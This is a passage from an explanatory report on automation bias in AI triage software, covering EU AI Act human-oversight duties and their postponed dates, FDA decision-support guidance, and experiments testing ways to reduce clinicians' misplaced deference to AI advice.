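A supplier can't avoid the high-risk category just by having a nurse make the final decision. The European Commission treats human oversight as one of the duties that follow from the classification.

Those duties include human oversight, under Article 14. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use it in a particular case, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and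 authority. If a nurse were the person responsible for oversight, a rule that she needs a doctor's permission to reject an alert would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

None of these duties applies yet to triage software. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect six days earlier and postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, there are now two dates:

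| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses on the Act's list (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

The date when a triage tool's legal duties start depends on whether it is a medical device. Under the draft guidelines, a tool that is a medical device and needs an independent safety assessment follows the product route, and one that is not a device follows the stand-alone route. A model that estimates a patient's risk of dying or needing intensive care would probably count as a device, so its duties would start in August 2028. Software that only sorts patients would have to comply from December 2027.

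Lawyers disagree on whether the two routes are alternatives. Osborne Clarke (2026), in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health*, interprets the draft as applying both routes at once to triage tools that are medical devices. The draft's wording fits the view that they are alternatives better, but the draft is not binding. The rules for devices may also change again. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, reports that the Commission can exempt devices from duties that medical-device law already imposes, and that a proposed reform would move most AI requirements into that law.

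Article 14 may do little about automation bias even once it applies. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts most of the responsibility on the companies that supply AI and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A supplier can warn users about overreliance but has no control over how many nurses work in triage. According to the analysis, the awareness requirement will probably also be difficult to enforce. A court would struggle to establish whether a nurse was aware of automation bias when accepting a score, and being aware of the bias does not guarantee resisting it, as the trained physicians in Qazi's trial showed. There is still no official technical standard for adequate oversight. By October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk AI had appeared, and it covered quality management.

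### Whether there is time to review a score

The right to override a score is of little use to a nurse who has no time to check whether an override is needed. If a nurse who just keeps up with arrivals at four minutes per patient spent another 30 seconds on each score, about seven extra people would be waiting after four hours. Reviewing only the disagreements would take much less time. In the worked example, the hurried nurse disagrees with the software on 27% of patients, so the queue would grow by only about two people. But this would miss every case in which the nurse and the software make the same mistake.

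Practical problems can add far more than 30 seconds. One of the Shanghai nurses recalled that so many windows opened while she entered a patient's details that five or six people were queuing by the time she finished. In a control room, operators can't review each alarm separately during an alarm flood.

The European rules set no minimum time for human oversight. Article 14 requires oversight measures to be appropriate and proportionate, so one could argue that four minutes is too short.

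American law deals with time more directly. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA reasoned that clinicians making critical, time-sensitive decisions are unlikely to have time for such a review, so software for these decisions does not qualify, however clear its explanations are. The FDA reissued the guidance in January 2026 and still considers whether clinicians have time for the review.

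In the United States, a clinician's ability to review a recommendation can exempt software from device regulation, but only if the clinician has time to do so. In the EU, by contrast, triage software stays in the high-risk category even with a human reviewer, and the law then requires oversight without saying how long it should take.

The FDA's approach is more realistic about triage because it makes the software subject to regulation as a device rather than relying on a rushed nurse to check it. This does not settle who is liable when a patient is harmed. A nurse who follows or overrides a regulated tool can still face a complaint, and the hospital's own rules may be the only guidance on what the nurse should have done.

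## Tests of ways to reduce misplaced deference

A useful countermeasure has to make people reject more wrong advice without making them reject more correct advice, and in triage it must also work when time is short. Persuading nurses to ignore the software would stop them from accepting wrong scores, but in the worked example, a hurried nurse who ignores the flag causes more harm than one who always follows it.

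None of the tests below involved staff triaging real patients, and only two of the countermeasures in the table have been tested under different time limits.

| Countermeasure | Participants and task | Time limit varied |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure and traffic light | 72 physicians, written cases | No |
| Warning about AI errors | Students and online volunteers, simulated tissue samples | No |
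| More transparent advice | Participants assigning simulated vehicles | Yes |
| Own answer before the advice | Online volunteers treating imaginary aliens | Yes |
| Withholding doubtful advice | 259 clinicians, written cases | No |

### A traffic light beside the advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reported that physicians still followed wrong recommendations after twenty hours of AI training. Qazi and colleagues then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). Seventy-two AI-trained physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy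 on standard medical tests, along with a rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

According to the trial's registration, the light's color depended on confidence ratings from three language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had also generated the advice being rated. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if all three ratings were 100%.

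Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is an average over all six cases, so it doesn't separate the effect when the advice was wrong from the effect when it was right. If the cues made no difference in the three cases with right advice, they raised scores in the three with wrong advice by about 15 points. That would be roughly two-thirds of the 23 points by which wrong advice seems to have lowered physicians' scores in the earlier trial. If the cues made physicians doubt right advice and score 5 points lower in those cases, the gain in the cases with wrong advice would have been about 20 points. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the light together, so it can't show which of them helped.

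The light may work less well on a model's own errors. In the trial, GPT-5.1 rated advice that people had altered, so there was no particular reason for it to make the same mistake. A model that has made a mistake may rate its own answer highly, and the other two models may have learned the same mistake from similar text. Averaging can also hide a single rating that signals serious doubt. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90% and the three ratings are 99%, 99% and 75%, the average is 91% and the light is orange.

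A red light is also less likely to be correct when errors are rare. Suppose it appears for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights mark wrong recommendations. If one in ten is wrong, only 47% do, and a physician who rejected every recommendation with a red light would reject more right ones than wrong ones. About 2% of the recommendations without a red light would still be wrong, and physicians might check those less carefully than they would if the system had no warning lights.

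The physicians had about 75 minutes for the six cases. A triage nurse could take in a colour at a glance, but a red light only prompts a second look, which takes time. Such signals do not always help, even in simpler tasks. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment with simulated vehicles in which showing people how confident the automation was did not improve their use of its advice.

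### Warnings about AI errors

A simpler approach is to tell people beforehand that the AI makes mistakes. Experiments on this build on *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), in which students judged whether images of tissue had more dark or more light cells to decide whether a fictional patient had a disease. An AI labelled 50 of 60 images correctly but always mislabelled the ten with 40% dark and 60% light cells. Students with the AI got an average of 2.2 of these ten wrong, compared with 0.7 for students without it. In a further experiment, people kept making the AI's errors after they stopped having its help. A nurse's decisions during a software outage may therefore differ from those of a nurse who has never used the software.

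Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, added warnings to the same task in three experiments. In the first, 175 students were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told that 80% were correct, or told nothing about its accuracy. In the other two, only some of the online volunteers read a general warning that AI can be biased and make errors. The table gives the share of wrong answers on the kind of image that the AI always mislabelled.

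| Experiment and message | AI on | AI switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating the AI's error rate rather than its accuracy. Their first experiment gives little support for this, because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. The only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no figure, in the second half of the period with the AI on.

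The general warning nearly halved errors in the second experiment. The third experiment repeated the second almost exactly, but this time the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on, and both warned and unwarned people did far worse than people without the AI. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still helped after the AI was switched off, because only the unwarned group then did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

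The warnings did not seem to make people reject correct advice. In the first experiment, error rates on the images the AI labelled correctly were similar in all three groups. This is a weak test, because people could classify nearly all of those images without help. A hurried nurse is much less accurate without help, so doubting a correct flag would more often lead to an error.

Nobody in these experiments had a deadline. A warning that staff read before a shift takes no time away from patients. However, the online sessions lasted about 14 minutes, and a nurse who sees a warning every day for months may stop noticing it.

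### Explanations when time is short

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, tested whether making an automated aid more transparent can offset the effects of a deadline. Participants assigned the best uncrewed vehicle to each of a series of missions. The aid recommended a vehicle, and participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the advice. The aid's display was more transparent for some decisions than for others. In research of this kind, a transparent display may show the aid's goals, the reasons for its advice and the predicted outcome of following it.

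Tatasciore and Loft found that people used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload when they had 12 seconds than when they had longer. Greater transparency improved accuracy, and people trusted the aid more and found it more usable. But transparency did not reduce the harm from the shorter time limit. Hurried people may therefore do better with an explanation than without one, but they still do worse than people who have time to read it. They conclude that time pressure can affect how people process even highly transparent information.

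Accuracy here counts both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, so the result does not show which improved. The time limits are also closer to those in a control room than those in triage. A nurse with four minutes can read a one-line reason such as "low oxygen level", but an operator who gets an alarm every few seconds can't read a reason for each.

Explanations can also increase deference to wrong advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency made people faster and more accurate but also more dependent on the automation. An experiment with physicians shows how these effects can combine. The AI explained its diagnosis either by highlighting part of the image or by showing similar images from earlier cases, according to *AI Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, a news article from the Radiological Society of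 North America.

| Physicians' accuracy | AI highlights part of the image | AI shows similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Highlighting gained 7.5 points when the advice was right and lost 2.5 when it was wrong, so on these figures it improves results overall if more than a quarter of the advice is right. It also led physicians to trust the AI's diagnosis sooner, whether or not it was correct. Highlighting therefore saves time but fails the first requirement of a countermeasure, because physicians did not reject more of the wrong advice.

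### Answering before seeing the advice

Software can also make people think for themselves by asking for their own answer first, delaying its advice or showing it only on request. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested these three designs, which they called cognitive forcing functions. The designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people disliked the ones that reduced it most. According to *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* (2026), reviews tend to list countermeasures as recommendations without assessing how well they work, which makes experiments like this easy to overlook.

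In the alien experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people who gave their own answer first followed less of the flawed advice but took 14 seconds longer per alien. If a nurse who just keeps up with arrivals at four minutes per patient took 14 seconds longer with each one, about three more people would be waiting after four hours. A fixed delay before each score would also lengthen the queue if the nurse could do nothing useful in the meantime.

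Asking for an answer first may add less time in triage. Participants in the alien task had to solve a puzzle before they could answer, whereas a nurse has usually formed a view by the time the vital signs are in the record. Entering a provisional level might take only a few seconds. It would also give the hospital the first answer it needs to measure deference. A hospital that wanted only the measurement could ask for a provisional level on a random tenth of patients.

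Asking for a first answer may also make people less likely to accept correct advice. The trauma providers studied by Mastrianni and colleagues mostly kept their wrong first answers when the recommendation was right, and hurried people may reconsider even less. During a rush, this design could replace some overreliance with underreliance. That would be worse for the hurried nurse in the worked example, whose first answer is less reliable than the flag.

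### Withholding doubtful advice

Under selective display, the software shows its advice only when the advice is likely to help. Most tests of this idea have been simulations. One used answers from 40 clinicians who looked for torn ligaments on 200 knee MRI scans, with and without an AI. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. It corrected 833 wrong answers and turned 132 right answers into wrong ones.

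Few of those 132 reversals can have been random changes of mind, because clinicians changed about 24% of their correct unaided answers to wrong ones when the AI was wrong, but fewer than 1% when it was right, although those scans may also have been easier. The researchers calculated that hiding the AI's answer on the 16 riskiest scans would have cut the harmful reversals from 132 to 77 and the corrections only from 833 to 806, reducing total mistakes by about 9%. But they chose the 16 scans using the same answers they used to calculate this benefit, so it would probably be smaller on new scans.

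The calculation also assumes that clinicians who know the AI has withheld its answer will decide as they would without an AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 American clinicians. They read written cases of acute respiratory failure, three without AI and then six with it, and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. For half of the clinicians, the software hid its wrong predictions, plus a few right ones, and stated that it deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the predictions that the software would hide.

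| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions removed almost all of the extra unneeded treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though the clinicians had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Clinicians may also have thought more about the conditions for which they saw a prediction.

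In triage, leaving the suggested level blank could have the same effect. Selective display would then not reduce missed critical illnesses, the more harmful error. A hospital could instead treat a withheld score as a reason to reassess the patient, but this would take time and needs its own test.

Tiredness or haste could explain part of the rise in missed treatments, because every clinician worked without AI first. The miss rate was about ten percentage points higher in the later cases, whether the software showed its predictions or hid them. The researchers also compared each AI group only with the cases without AI, so it is uncertain whether withholding predictions led to better decisions than showing them.

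The researchers in this experiment used the correct diagnoses to decide what the software would hide, an advantage no real system has. A hospital would need a second model to guess which predictions are wrong. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) built such models and tested them on emergency triage records from two American hospitals. The main model predicted death or intensive care, and the second model, called an auditor, hid predictions it classified as likely to be wrong or uncertain. When the main model was more accurate than the clinicians, combining the clinicians' judgments with the remaining predictions gave better results than the clinicians alone.

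Of the tests of selective display, this one is the closest to real triage, but a computer program stood in for the clinicians. The program always accepted the model's warning for older patients and others with complex or serious problems, and accepted it 20% of the time for everyone else. It never accepted a prediction that a patient was less ill than the nurse had thought. The simulation therefore doesn't test whether nurses would lower a patient's priority because of a wrong score or treat a missing score as reassurance.

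### Training with machine errors

The clinicians in the knee study also had training. Before they began, the researchers showed them examples of right and wrong AI diagnoses and told them not to rely on low-confidence ones. Low-confidence answers still misled them most often. When the researchers interviewed 20 of them afterwards, all denied that the AI had misled them. Staff who don't notice when the AI misleads them may not see why they need training, so it may help to show them cases where they reversed their own answers.

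Practice with software that has been set to make mistakes could provide that evidence. Vicente and Matute cite experiments in which people who saw an AI fail early followed it less afterwards, but they warn that a bad first impression can also make people too reluctant to use it. A training session with errors in half of the cases could teach nurses to distrust software that is right nine times in ten. In a better session, nurses would see the errors the local software makes, at close to their real frequency, and learn after each case whether they should have followed the score. The session should also include timed practice, since the alien experiment suggests that untimed behaviour may not predict how people act under time pressure.

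Experience with AI may also help. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, withholding predictions raised the rate of missed treatments by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such software at work, but by only 2 among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians and more older people, so experience may not explain the difference.

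*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of scans for collapsed lungs, points out that junior doctors gain the most from correct alerts and are also the most easily misled by wrong ones. Hospitals therefore can't avoid the trade-off by hiding alerts only from junior staff, because that would remove both the benefit and the harm.

### A second reviewer for disputed cases

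Most of these measures rely on a hurried person thinking harder. A department could instead send a patient to a second nurse whenever the first nurse and the software disagree, which would add time where it is most useful. No published trial appears to have tested this in triage, but the worked example gives an estimate of what it could achieve.

The hurried nurse's judgment differs from the flag for about 266 of every 1,000 patients, 19 of whom are critically ill. If a second nurse with enough time reviews all 266 and makes errors independently of both the first nurse and the flag, total harm per 1,000 patients is about 75 units, compared with 185 when the flag is always followed. At 15 arrivals an hour, four patients an hour need a review, which takes 24 minutes of the second nurse's time at six minutes each. Giving every patient six minutes instead of four would take 30 extra minutes an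 hour and leave 92.5 units of harm. Even a second nurse as rushed as the first would reduce the harm to about 147 units.

These gains depend on the reviewer judging independently. A reviewer who always sided with the software would not reduce the harm, and one who always sided with a colleague would increase it. The department could reduce this risk by hiding both earlier answers until the reviewer has chosen a level. It would also need the first nurse to enter a level before seeing the score, because otherwise a nurse who defers leaves no disagreement to review. Patients whom both the nurse and the software had missed would still not be reviewed.
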